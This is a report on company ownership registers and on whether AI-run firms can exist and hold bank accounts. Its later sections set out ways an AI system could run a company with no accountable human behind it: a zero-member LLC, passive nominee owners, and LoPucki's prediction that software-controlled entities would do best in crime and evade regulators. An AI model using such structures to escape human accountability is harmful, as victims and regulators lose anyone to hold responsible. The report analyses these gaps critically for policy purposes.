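|---|---|---|---|
| Who must declare owners | About 20,000 foreign companies, for non-US owners only | Nearly all companies | Nearly all companies |
| Who checks the entry | No routine check | Identity checks on directors and owners since November 2025 | National registers, with wider powers due by July 2027 |
| Who may read it | Police, other authorities, some banks | Anyone | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest; some countries allow more |
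| Can a company declare that it has no owner to name? | US companies declare nothing | Yes | Yes, but it must name its senior managers |

### The American database

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021. Under the rule that took effect in 2024, about 32 million companies had to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. New companies also had to name the person who filed their founding papers. The public could not see the database. Anyone who deliberately filed a false report risked up to two years in prison, but the rule included no routine check that the person named was the real owner.

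The database was never fully tested. In December 2024, four weeks before the deadline for existing companies, a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule nationwide, and a second order followed in January. The last of these orders stopped applying on 18 February 2025. Twelve days later, Treasury announced that it would not enforce the rule against US citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule of 26 March exempted all companies formed in the United States, and the final rule of August 2026 made the exemption permanent. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, the interim rule left only about 20,000 companies required to report, all foreign firms registered to do business in the United States.

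The Act is still law, although Treasury has cut back the reporting rule so far that hardly any company has to comply with it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes a December 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court found the Act, on its face, to be within Congress's powers and compatible with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act on the first day of its 2026 term.

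Treasury's main reason for exempting domestic companies is cost. The interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), repeats an earlier estimate that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, or a little under $700 per company. Under the Act, Treasury must minimise burdens on business and may exempt classes of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against crime. Treasury decided that domestic companies met both conditions, on the grounds that most are small and honest. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent says the change will not compromise national security.

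Many others wanted the exemption. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* describes 26 states backing a challenge to the Act, arguing that compliance would take more than 150 million hours and cost nearly $30 billion in two years. In January 2026, more than 100 trade associations also argued on privacy grounds that the government had no reason to store sensitive details about business owners who no longer had to file, according to the S Corporation Association's *Finish the Job on CTA* (2026).

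Honest owners would have paid nearly all of the cost, most of it in the first year. For later years, FinCEN had estimated $3.3 billion for new reports and $2.3 billion for updates. Nobody had put a comparable figure on the benefits. FinCEN conceded in the interim rule that it had not yet been able to do a robust quantitative analysis and that its estimates of the value of the information were partly speculative. A register could still be useful even though most companies are honest, because its purpose is to help investigators find the owners of the few that aren't.

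Treasury acknowledged that the exemption could increase the risk of illicit finance, and that in its 2022 assessment it had identified the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness. It answered that banks would still ask companies who owns them. But a bank generally accepts what the customer's representative says about ownership, and since February 2026 it has had to ask less often. A company that banks abroad, or that only owns a house, may never deal with an American bank.

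Whether a company is foreign or domestic is also a poor guide to risk. Treasury kept the duty to report owners for foreign companies because corrupt officials and sanctions evaders abroad use companies to reach the American financial system. But domestic companies are exempt whoever owns them. A foreign official who registers a company from his own country in Delaware must be named to FinCEN, but he can avoid this by forming a new Delaware company instead. The invented consultants in the provider studies asked American providers to sell them this kind of company. Conversely, a foreign company with only American owners files a report that names no owner, as McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) explains.

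Critics made much the same complaint. *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (Leddy, 2026) quotes Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. as saying that Treasury had made it harder to investigate drug cartels' finances while claiming to put the cartels under maximum pressure. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, warned that the FATF might censure the United States in the evaluation it was then carrying out.

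### Deleting what companies had filed

In the August rule, FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information it already held on domestic companies and on anyone it reasonably believed to be a US person, for example because they had submitted an American passport or driving licence. Bisanz and colleagues explain that FinCEN plans a single round of deletion, which will not cover anything filed after 10 February 2027. A new administration or a court could restore the duty to report but not the deleted records, so companies would have to file again.

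On 27 October 2026 twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and stop the deletion. The plaintiffs include Delaware and Nevada, whose providers were among the worst in the field experiments. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), the states argue, among other things, that FinCEN violated the Act, skipped required steps and failed to consult other departments properly. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), the states also say the rules effectively repeal the Act, while Treasury replies that the Act lets the Secretary exempt classes of companies.

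The text of the law gives each side some support. Congress granted a power to exempt companies, but it seems unlikely that it would set up a register of 32 million companies and mean the exemption to cover more than 99.9% of them. No court has yet ruled on this. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that domestic companies might have to report again if the states win, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting data.

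### Britain's open register

Britain opened its register in 2016 and let anyone search it for free. Companies must declare each "person with significant control". This means anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the directors, or exercises significant influence or control in another way, even without owning any of the company.

For years Companies House published almost anything companies sent in. One company's director was listed as "Il Ladro di Galline", Italian for "the chicken thief". *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the ownership entries by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two, including one not yet born, and five people who between them controlled more than 6,000 companies. Many of the infants were presumably typing errors. Companies House could have caught them with a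 simple check on the date of birth, which suggests it did little to verify information that was harder to check.

More than 335,000 companies declared that they had no beneficial owner. This can be true, for instance when five people each own 20%. But the entry looks the same either way, so a reader of the register can't tell which companies have no beneficial owner and which are hiding one.

Global Witness could do this analysis only because the register was open to the public. A closed register may list just as many infants, but only officials could notice them.

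Filing false entries carried little risk. In 2013 Kevin Brewer, a British businessman, registered a company that listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director without his knowledge, then wrote to tell him how easy it had been. He did the same with two other politicians in 2016. The authorities prosecuted him, and in 2018 he had to pay more than £12,000 in fines and costs. The government called this the first successful prosecution of its kind.

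### A year of identity checks

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to question and reject filings, and it made identity verification compulsory. Since 18 November 2025, nobody can form a British company until its directors have verified their identity. Persons with significant control have 14 days after the company is formed to verify theirs, so a company can exist for two weeks before anybody has verified its owner's identity.

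People can verify their identity for free through the government's online service, or they can use an incorporation provider authorised by Companies House. Each person receives a code, which they attach to every role they hold. A fraudster can no longer just type in Vince Cable's name, because he would also need Cable's code. The second route relies on incorporation providers, and British ones were among the least likely to ask for identification in the first provider study. Authorised providers have to meet a set standard and answer to a supervisor, but nobody has yet tested them with disguised customers.

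Existing directors had a year to verify their identities. The deadline was tied to their company's confirmation statement, an annual filing in which a company confirms its details. The published figures use different units, so they don't form a single series.

| Date (2026) | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| January | People with a personal code | More than 2.5 million |
| May | Controlling shareholders in default | 183,000 |
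| End of June | Directors who had confirmed a verified identity | 55% |
| End of June | Persons with significant control who had done so | 42% |
| 11 November | Companies that had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement | 88.1% |
| 18 November | Live companies that had complied | About 90% |

The January count is from Companies House's *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026), and the June figures are from Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). Spotlight on Corruption obtained the number of defaulters through a freedom of information request and reported it in *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*. The same request showed that Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026. The register held 5.5 million companies, some of which may have received more than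 one letter.

In *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, Salvador (2026) reports the 88.1% and adds that another 11.4% of companies were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The 12 million appointments are roles, so a person with five directorships counts five times. The company figure may also overstate compliance among owners. Persons with significant control who are not directors of the same company follow a separate timetable, so a measure tied to the confirmation statement may miss some of them. In June, owners were well behind directors.

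Reaching about 90% in a year is still a good result for a register of that size. It came from a universal legal deadline and many reminders, whereas telling providers about the FATF standard had made no measurable difference to their behavior.

The remaining companies matter more than their share suggests, because people who can't or won't prove their identity will be concentrated among them. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) sets the end of March 2027 as the date by which every company will have complied or be on the way to compliance or enforcement. Companies House also intends to mark the public entries of companies that miss their deadline. A supplier or bank that sees the warning could refuse to deal with the company, which may hurt it more than a fine.

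The first fines from Insolvency Service prosecutions over identity verification were small. A London court convicted three directors in September 2026 and fined them £80, £166 and £307, before costs and surcharges, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). The highest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but had let an unverified colleague keep acting as a director. All three had also failed to file a confirmation statement on time. Nothing in the published account suggests that any of them was hiding, and two verified late, before their case came to court. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how the system would deal with a determined fraudster.

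### A verified name can still be the wrong one

Identity verification, like a bank's passport check, doesn't establish that Joan Pritchard controls the company. If she pays a cousin to verify his identity and declare that he owns Tern Street, the register will show a real director and a real owner, both with valid codes, but the entry will be false.

Companies House reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data since the checks began, and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for persons with significant control. Both numbers are small compared with the 12 million verified appointments. Most entries may have been right to begin with, but people who had registered a fictitious director were unlikely to correct the entry, so the corrections measure carelessness much better than fraud.

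Another British register shows that owners can remain hidden even when checks are in place. Since August 2022, foreign companies that own property in Britain have had to register their beneficial owners, and a regulated British firm must verify the details. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Advani, Poux and colleagues examined about 152,000 properties held through such companies. For 71% of them, or about 109,000, the public could not find out who the beneficial owner was. Some companies had broken the law, but gaps in the law were the larger problem, especially for property held in trust. A company could name a professional trustee and comply fully with the law without revealing to the public who benefited from the property.

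### Europe's closed registers

EU countries have had to keep registers of beneficial owners under a 2015 directive, and a 2018 amendment opened them to the general public. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down public access. The cases came from Luxembourg, where one company owner argued that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. The court held that public access seriously interfered with privacy and the protection of personal data, and that the EU had not shown it was strictly necessary.

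The court accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. But several countries closed their registers altogether, some within days, and only later worked out how to restore access for these groups and journalists. Reporters who had used the registers to trace sanctioned Russians lost access in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine.

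The package of laws that the EU adopted in 2024 tries to settle the matter in stages:

- By 10 July 2026, member states had to give access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, researchers and campaigners who work on financial crime.
- By 10 July 2027, they must give their registers wider powers to verify entries, including inspections at a company's premises.
- From 10 July 2027, a regulation will apply the same definition of a beneficial owner directly in every member state, with a threshold of 25% or more. For riskier kinds of company the European Commission may lower it, normally to 15% or less.

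On paper, the European design will have stronger verification than the British one, because an inspector who visits a company can ask who actually gives the orders. But far fewer people than in Britain will be able to read the entries and notice a mistake. The outcome will depend on whether the registers hire inspectors, and the law does not set how many inspections they must carry out.

### Does disclosure change what people do?

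A register could also deter people who want secrecy from buying or forming companies, because they would have to declare themselves. The best-known test of this comes from the American property market. In 2016 FinCEN ordered title insurers, who insure a buyer against defects in ownership, to report the people behind companies that paid cash for expensive homes. The orders covered only Manhattan and the Miami area at first and expanded later, so researchers could compare sales in affected and unaffected counties.

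In *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, Hundtofte and Rantala (2018) reported that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70% after the orders. If that is correct, most of these buyers had been using companies to stay anonymous, and asking for their names was enough to deter them. The figure spread widely among supporters of ownership registers.

*The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) re-examined the orders using their staggered introduction across counties and the price thresholds below which no report was due. It found little or no effect on how many homes companies bought for cash. A fall of 70% would have been hard to miss in such data, so the earlier figure should no longer count as evidence that disclosure deters buyers.

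The null result doesn't prove that ownership disclosure is useless. The reports went to FinCEN, not the public, and buyers may have doubted that anyone would check or act on them. Police may also have found the reports useful in cases already under way, which sales figures could not show. But the result fits what happened with providers. After a decade of new laws, including new public registers, anonymous companies were about as easy to buy by email as before.

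There is no comparable study yet of Britain's identity checks. They are only a year old, and a count of verified appointments measures compliance, not whether fraudsters find it harder to use British companies. A useful test would count how many false declarations of ownership the registry accepts from trained applicants. The test would need official permission because a false filing is a crime.

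### What would an AI-run firm have to enter?

Suppose Pritchard owns all of Tern Street and an AI system runs it. In the United States she now reports nothing to FinCEN. Many states also let people form a limited liability company without saying who owns it, as long as they name someone in the state who can receive legal documents. Under the 2024 rule, she would have had to declare herself as the owner. In its guidance, FinCEN also said it expected every company to have at least one individual in substantial control, so a company run entirely by software would have had no obvious way to report who controlled it.

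In Britain she would be listed as the person with significant control because of her shares, and she could also be listed as the director. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, who must verify their identity before the company can be formed. For an AI-run firm, this is the hardest registry requirement to avoid, because it applies even if the firm spreads its shares among many people. A director also has legal duties that a contact person does not.

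If five passive investors each hold 20% of a British company, there may be nobody who meets any of the tests for significant control. The company can then file an official statement that it has no registrable person, provided that it knows this or has reasonable cause to believe it. Hundreds of thousands of companies had filed some version of this statement by 2018. Someone who holds no shares but writes the AI system's instructions and decides what it may spend might count as exercising significant influence. However, the register doesn't record what makes a company's decisions, so the company would have to recognise this influence and declare it.

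A company could file a similar statement with an EU register, but from July 2027 it will also have to explain why it can't identify a beneficial owner and give the details of all its senior managing officials. Tern Street's investors would have to name someone. An inspector could visit that person and ask what the software had bought last week, but someone appointed only to sign the annual accounts might not know.

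## Can an AI-run firm get legal existence and a bank account?

In every example so far, Tern Street had owners, even if they took no part in running it. Some legal scholars argue that an American company can also exist without owners. If they are right, an AI-run firm could lawfully exist with no accountable human behind it. Delaware is considering a new type of company designed for AI management. A few businesses already advertise AI agents (software that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) that form ordinary companies and apply for bank accounts.

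### A company whose last member resigns

The law calls the owners of a limited liability company (LLC) its members. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later articles, the law professor Shawn Bayern describes how an LLC might end up with none. Joan Pritchard would need three steps:

1. She forms Tern Street Supplies LLC as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which commits the company to do whatever the software decides.
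3. She resigns as a member, and nobody replaces her.

The software is still not a legal person. Tern Street owns the printers and makes the contracts, and under the operating agreement the software's choices count as Tern Street's.

The obstacle is that the uniform LLC act, a model law that a number of states have adopted, dissolves a company once it has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern points out that an operating agreement can override most of the act's rules, and that this one isn't on the list of exceptions. Pritchard's agreement could therefore let Tern Street continue without members. As a fallback, Bayern suggests two companies that own each other, so that each has a member but no human members.

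Matthew Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would be unlikely to accept this reading, because legislators never meant to create companies without owners. The operating agreement is also a problem, because it is an agreement of the members, and once they have all left it is unclear whose agreement it is or who could change it. Delaware's LLC statute is less accommodating than the uniform act, since a company that loses its last member dissolves unless a new one joins. No court appears to have ruled on Bayern's method. It has some support in the wording of the uniform act but very little in its purpose, and a careful lawyer would not rely on it.

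Even if the method is unlawful, it could go unnoticed for a long time. Delaware's registry does not record an LLC's members, and FinCEN no longer asks American companies who owns them. Pritchard could satisfy the bank by opening the account first and resigning afterwards. Unless something made the bank check again, the software could go on paying suppliers while the bank's file still named her.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). His term covers any legal entity that no human controls, whether or not it has members on paper, and he argues that software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. He expected such entities to do best in crime and other antisocial business. He thought governments would find them hard to stop because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can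 also move quickly to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict.

The provider experiments support LoPucki's point about ignorance, at least for the United States, but his prediction about crime is still untested. Whether Bayern is right about companies with no members matters less than it may seem, because Pritchard could get much the same result by leaving five passive investors on the books.

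### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

These laws probably do little to stop AI-run firms. They prevent software from being a legal person, so it could not own the printers or be sued over them. But Tern Street, like any company, is already a legal person, and the laws don't require a human to make its decisions.

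Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, as well as denying them personhood. That would outlaw an openly AI-run firm. But Pritchard could still call herself the manager and let the software do the work, and nothing in the registry would look unusual.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

By contrast, a Delaware state committee has drafted *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), which would create an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The draft, dated 2 June 2026, would require an AI agent to manage each AIC's business. AICs would exist only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules.

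Each AIC would have exactly one member, which the draft says can be either an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. But the successful sandbox applicant has to become the member, and only entities, which the draft defines to exclude individuals, may apply. So no individual could directly own an AIC during the trial. The option of an individual member would matter only if Delaware later made the AIC a permanent type of company.

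Pritchard would therefore need an ordinary Delaware company to own her AIC, and she would have to supply some human names, though not necessarily her own. The application must name an individual as the point of contact, and the member must designate an individual, perhaps the same one, as its "member representative", who can act on its behalf. The draft does not require applicants to say on the form who owns the member, although the committee may ask for more details.

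| Who is told | What they learn | Is a human named? |
|---|---|---|
| The public, from the certificate of formation | The company's name and purpose, its member, its provider, and the fact that an AI agent runs it | Perhaps whoever signs for the member |
| The provider that accepts its legal papers | How to reach the member representative and how to send notices to the AI agent | Yes |
| The sandbox committee | The applicant's contact person, its key staff's legal troubles, its test plan and its capital | Yes |
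| Customers and suppliers | The member's name and contact details, the liability shield, the end date and where to complain | Not necessarily |

The committee's files would be exempt from Delaware's public records law, but the committee could share them with other agencies, federal and foreign regulators, and grand juries. A school that bought printers from the AIC would learn the name of Pritchard's holding company, but would have to go to court or to an official to learn Pritchard's own name.

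Much would also depend on the provider. The draft does not require anyone to verify the representative's identity, but the Secretary of State may issue rules on this, which the provider would have to follow. The draft would require providers to have a staffed office in Delaware and represent more than 50 other companies. Given Delaware providers' poor record in the first round of emails, the rules and their enforcement would matter more than the office.

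The draft rules out Bayern's method. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC also cannot be the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other. The applicant must swear that it is technically and operationally able to terminate the AI agent. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business until it designates a new agent, which it must do within 30 days. An AIC would therefore always have an owner with the power to stop it, but that owner would be another company, and the draft doesn't specify which human must be able to use that power.

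The trial would last 30 months from the date the law is put into practice, and each test could run for up to 24 months. AICs could do business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. A school or a wholesaler would qualify, but a private person buying a printer apparently would not.

An AIC could not carry on the business of banking, but that would not stop it from having a bank account. In practice it would need an account of some kind, because it must always hold a minimum amount in cash or easily sold securities. Any bank that took it on would still have to follow the federal rule. The bank would have to trace beneficial owners through the holding company and name one person in control, although by law no individual runs an AIC. The bank would probably name the member representative or an officer of the holding company.

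### Who pays when an AIC causes harm

As with an ordinary LLC, owning the company would not by itself make the owner liable for its debts. Under the draft, if the AIC had enough capital at the time of the harm, a creditor also could not reach the owner through the common arguments that the company was only the owner's tool or acted as the owner's representative. The owner would still be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

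The draft also stops an AIC from arguing that software has no state of mind. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its data and training, and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. This makes it easier to hold the company responsible for wrongs such as fraud, but does not attribute the agent's knowledge to any human.

Enough capital means, among other things, that the company's assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The owner must add money whenever needed to maintain that margin, and creditors can enforce this duty. If an AIC with $100,000 lost a $2 million lawsuit, the duty, read literally, would require the holding company to pay in more than $1.9 million. Under another section, however, the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". The draft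 does not specify which provision prevails, so the owner's protection could be very strong or quite weak. In either case, the holding company would normally protect Pritchard's own savings.

### Would a legal form make AI traceable?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the sponsors' case in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership behind the plan. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, he and his co-authors argued that the laws of several states don't clearly bar a company run entirely by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway, and that a legal identity gives victims a defined party to hold responsible and seek damages from. If the United States doesn't offer such a legal form, they expect the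 activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

The committee's chair, Patrick Callahan, made a similar argument at a June meeting, according to Spotlight Delaware. He said that AI agents already carry out transactions and that when something goes wrong, there is no clear party to hold accountable.

Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the same meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This is the competition between jurisdictions that LoPucki had in mind, although the drafters have still proposed capital requirements and supervision.

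Critics focus mainly on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it seemed too generous and that its justification was underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Critics have also objected to the exemption from public records law.

The claim about traceability is only partly convincing. An ordinary LLC already gives a victim somebody to sue. The AIC would add disclosures, some capital, a log of the AI agent's actions and an official who can shut the company down. All of these would help a victim, and the company's name would have to identify it as an AIC. But joining the trial is voluntary. An owner might accept the supervision to get a waiver from a state rule, but anyone who wants to avoid questions can form an ordinary LLC and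 tell nobody that software runs it.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to ask for documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into the plan's "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". TechSpot reports that Comer warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

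*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill had not been introduced by 19 November. A state representative on the drafting committee's sandbox panel expects the legislature to consider it in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Manfred and Aineko LLC

For now, anyone who wants an AI-run firm has to use an ordinary company. The best-known attempt involves Manfred, an AI agent built by ClawBank, a project that develops financial tools for AI agents. On 1 May 2026, ClawBank announced on X that Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio as evidence.

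*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, describes what Manfred did next. It completed Form SS-4, the application for a federal employer identification number (EIN), on the tax authority's website and received the number within seconds. It then opened an insured business account in the LLC's name, supplying the identification that federal law requires, and set up a crypto wallet, which doesn't require a bank's approval. It was due to start trading cryptocurrency by the end of May.

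ClawBank's developer is Justice Conder, whose firm, Fraction Software LLC, is in Kent, Ohio. He told the news site CoinDesk that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously started and completed its own incorporation. Claw Times makes the stronger claim that no human told Manfred what to do next at any step. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports the incorporation only as the developers' claim.

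Registration is the easiest part to check because company filings are public. But a filing shows only that a company exists, not whether Manfred chose to form Aineko LLC or Conder told it to. Even if Manfred filled in every form, a person had to decide what the software was for, give it access to the websites and pay the fee.

Form SS-4, the application for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), requires a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls the business or its money. Except for government bodies, this must be an individual, and the online application asks for that individual's taxpayer number. If Aineko LLC has a genuine EIN, somebody's name and taxpayer number were on the form. BlockEden.xyz does not identify that person. Conder is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

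The bank account is the weakest part of the story. JBizNews points out that a manifesto published in Manfred's name in April already claimed a bank account, though the company had not yet been registered. An account opened then could not have been in Aineko LLC's name. It may have belonged to Conder or another company, with Aineko LLC getting its own later, or the manifesto may have been wrong. The bank would know, because it was required to identify whoever was behind the account. If it opened one for Aineko LLC without recording an individual, it broke the federal rule.

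Manfred is therefore decent evidence that software can fill in the forms, but not that a company can pass the checks without a human.

### Meow's "only human-touch step"

More is known about the human's role at Meow, a San Francisco company that offers business accounts through partner banks, though nearly all of it comes from Meow's own blog. In April 2026 Meow announced that AI agents could apply for an account and operate it. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) lists the identity check among the tasks an agent can complete. In May Meow added forming the business to what agents could do. Its chief executive, Arvanaghi, wrote in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) that "each agent can run its own LLC," with a separate account and card for each one.

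Some press coverage took this to mean that banks no longer needed a person. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* says that banks had always wanted a human to sign, then adds, "That lock just came off."

Meow's own demonstration contradicts this. In *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), a Meow employee describes forming a Delaware LLC by typing to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic:

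1. Claude asked what kind of company he wanted, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was.
2. He verified his identity on his phone with Plaid, a financial technology company, which took his Social Security number, driving licence and a selfie. Claude received only a confirmation.
3. Claude filed the company's papers with Delaware and applied for its EIN.
4. Claude submitted the account application, including answers about the source of the money that it based on his replies.
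5. A partner bank reviewed the application and opened the account.
6. Claude issued a company card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent a first invoice to a friend, who had agreed to receive it.

Crawford calls the identity check "the only human-touch step". The accounts are held at Grasshopper Bank, which is federally insured and so subject to the beneficial owner rule. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), written by one of Meow's investors, says that the legal account holder is still the human or the verified company, not the AI agent. Another page on Meow's site, *Which business banking tools let an AI agent onboard itself*, says that a person must first complete the identity check.

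So the bank gets a name, and a selfie matched to a driving licence is better proof of identity than the scans that many providers accepted in the field experiments. But the check takes place once, before the account opens. Crawford explains that, by default, an AI agent cannot move money unless a person approves. The customer can change this, and according to Archetype the settings range from human approval to full autonomy, which could let a customer leave the account to the software.

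Meow's blog posts are not entirely reliable even about its own product. In the April and May posts, Meow promises that the AI model never sees the account number, but in the June demonstration Claude returns it in the chat. The demonstration is also a single run by an employee with a simple company. Meow warns that scattered owners or an unusual business can lead to a longer review, as should happen under the risk-based approach, but it gives no figures on how many applications the bank questions or rejects.

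Arvanaghi recommends a separate company for each new project, partly because this keeps the "blast radius" small. An owner with 30 projects could then have 30 companies, all traceable to the same verified person. This helps an investigator identify the owner, but a creditor can normally collect only from the one company that owes the money.

Large banks have been more cautious. In October 2026, four of the biggest US banks decided that outside AI agents could look at customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Smaller banks are more welcoming, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. These policies concern who may operate an account, not who must be named when it opens. A customer JPMorgan turns away can try a smaller bank.

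### A shop run by Luna

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can manage. According to Quinn, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, runs daily operations and hires the employees. Luna also posts monthly updates on the shop's blog.

Of the three cases, Luna's comes closest to a fully AI-run firm, because the software manages a continuing business and not just its paperwork. Its legal position is also the clearest. Luna can't own stock, rent premises or employ anyone in its own name, so a person or company must do so. The people who launched the experiment did so openly, so an employee owed wages would know whom to approach first. Luna's control of daily operations doesn't show that it passed any of the gatekeepers' checks itself.

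The table shows which human was, or would have to be, involved at each step. It includes the tax authority because the authority's form also requires an individual.

| Case | Forming the company | Tax number | Bank account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC | A contact person and a member representative; the owner is another entity | An individual responsible party | Any individual with at least 25%, and one control person | Draft law and existing federal rules |
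| Manfred | Not established | An individual, identity not established | Not established | Developer's claims and a cited Ohio registration |
| Meow demonstration | The founder, who answered four questions | Presumably the founder | The founder, by identity document and selfie | Meow's own account |
| Andon Market | Not established | Not established | Not established | Press report on the shop's operation |

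## Is the person named the person in charge?

A check on an applicant, such as the one in Meow's demonstration, can establish up to three things: that an identity document is genuine, that it belongs to the applicant, and that the applicant controls the company. A bank can test the first two by comparing a driving licence with the issuing authority's records and a selfie with the licence photograph. Control may depend on a private contract, a family tie or a password, and no authority issues proof of it, so the bank relies mostly on what the applicant says.

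### Whose documents?

In the bank experiment, about a third of the requests for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. According to Findley and colleagues, these replies stated or implied that the company representative's documents would be enough.

Some bank employees may have assumed they were writing to the owner, and a colleague might have noticed the difference before the account opened. But a bank can easily put "passport copy" on every applicant's checklist, while finding out who owns the company takes judgement, because people can exercise ownership in many ways.

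Banks described the same weakness in interviews for the World Bank's *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study of how corrupt officials hide behind companies. When a company's representative had proper credentials, few banks asked whether that person was acting for someone undisclosed. A few compliance officers thought there was little point in asking, since a stand-in would come prepared to lie. In one jurisdiction, official guidance let banks treat the person in front of them as the beneficial owner, whoever really owned the company. Banks that investigated further said they seldom found conclusive proof and instead compared unrelated sources to see whether the customer's story was consistent.

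A bank can also have poor evidence about the right person. One of the companies bought for Sharman's audit was BCP Consolidated Enterprises of Nevada, which had nominee shareholders and a nominee director officially based in Panama. Its founding papers did not name the real owner. According to the World Bank, a major American bank opened an online account for the company on the basis of an uncertified scan of the client's driving licence, with an outdated address. The scan was weak proof of identity, but it was more useful than a certified copy of the nominee director's passport would have been, because it led to the customer.

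### The director who worked at Burger King

In December 2009 Thai special forces seized a cargo plane at Bangkok airport. Its manifest listed oil-drilling equipment, but it carried 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran, in breach of United Nations sanctions. A New Zealand company, SP Trading, had leased the plane. The company's only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who cooked at a Burger King in Auckland.

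GT Group, the provider that formed SP Trading, had recruited the company's director to sign company papers. Findley and colleagues write that she received $15 per document and knew nothing about the weapons until officials contacted her. A document published by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, lists her as director of 78 other New Zealand companies. If she signed one document for each company, she earned less than $1,200 in total.

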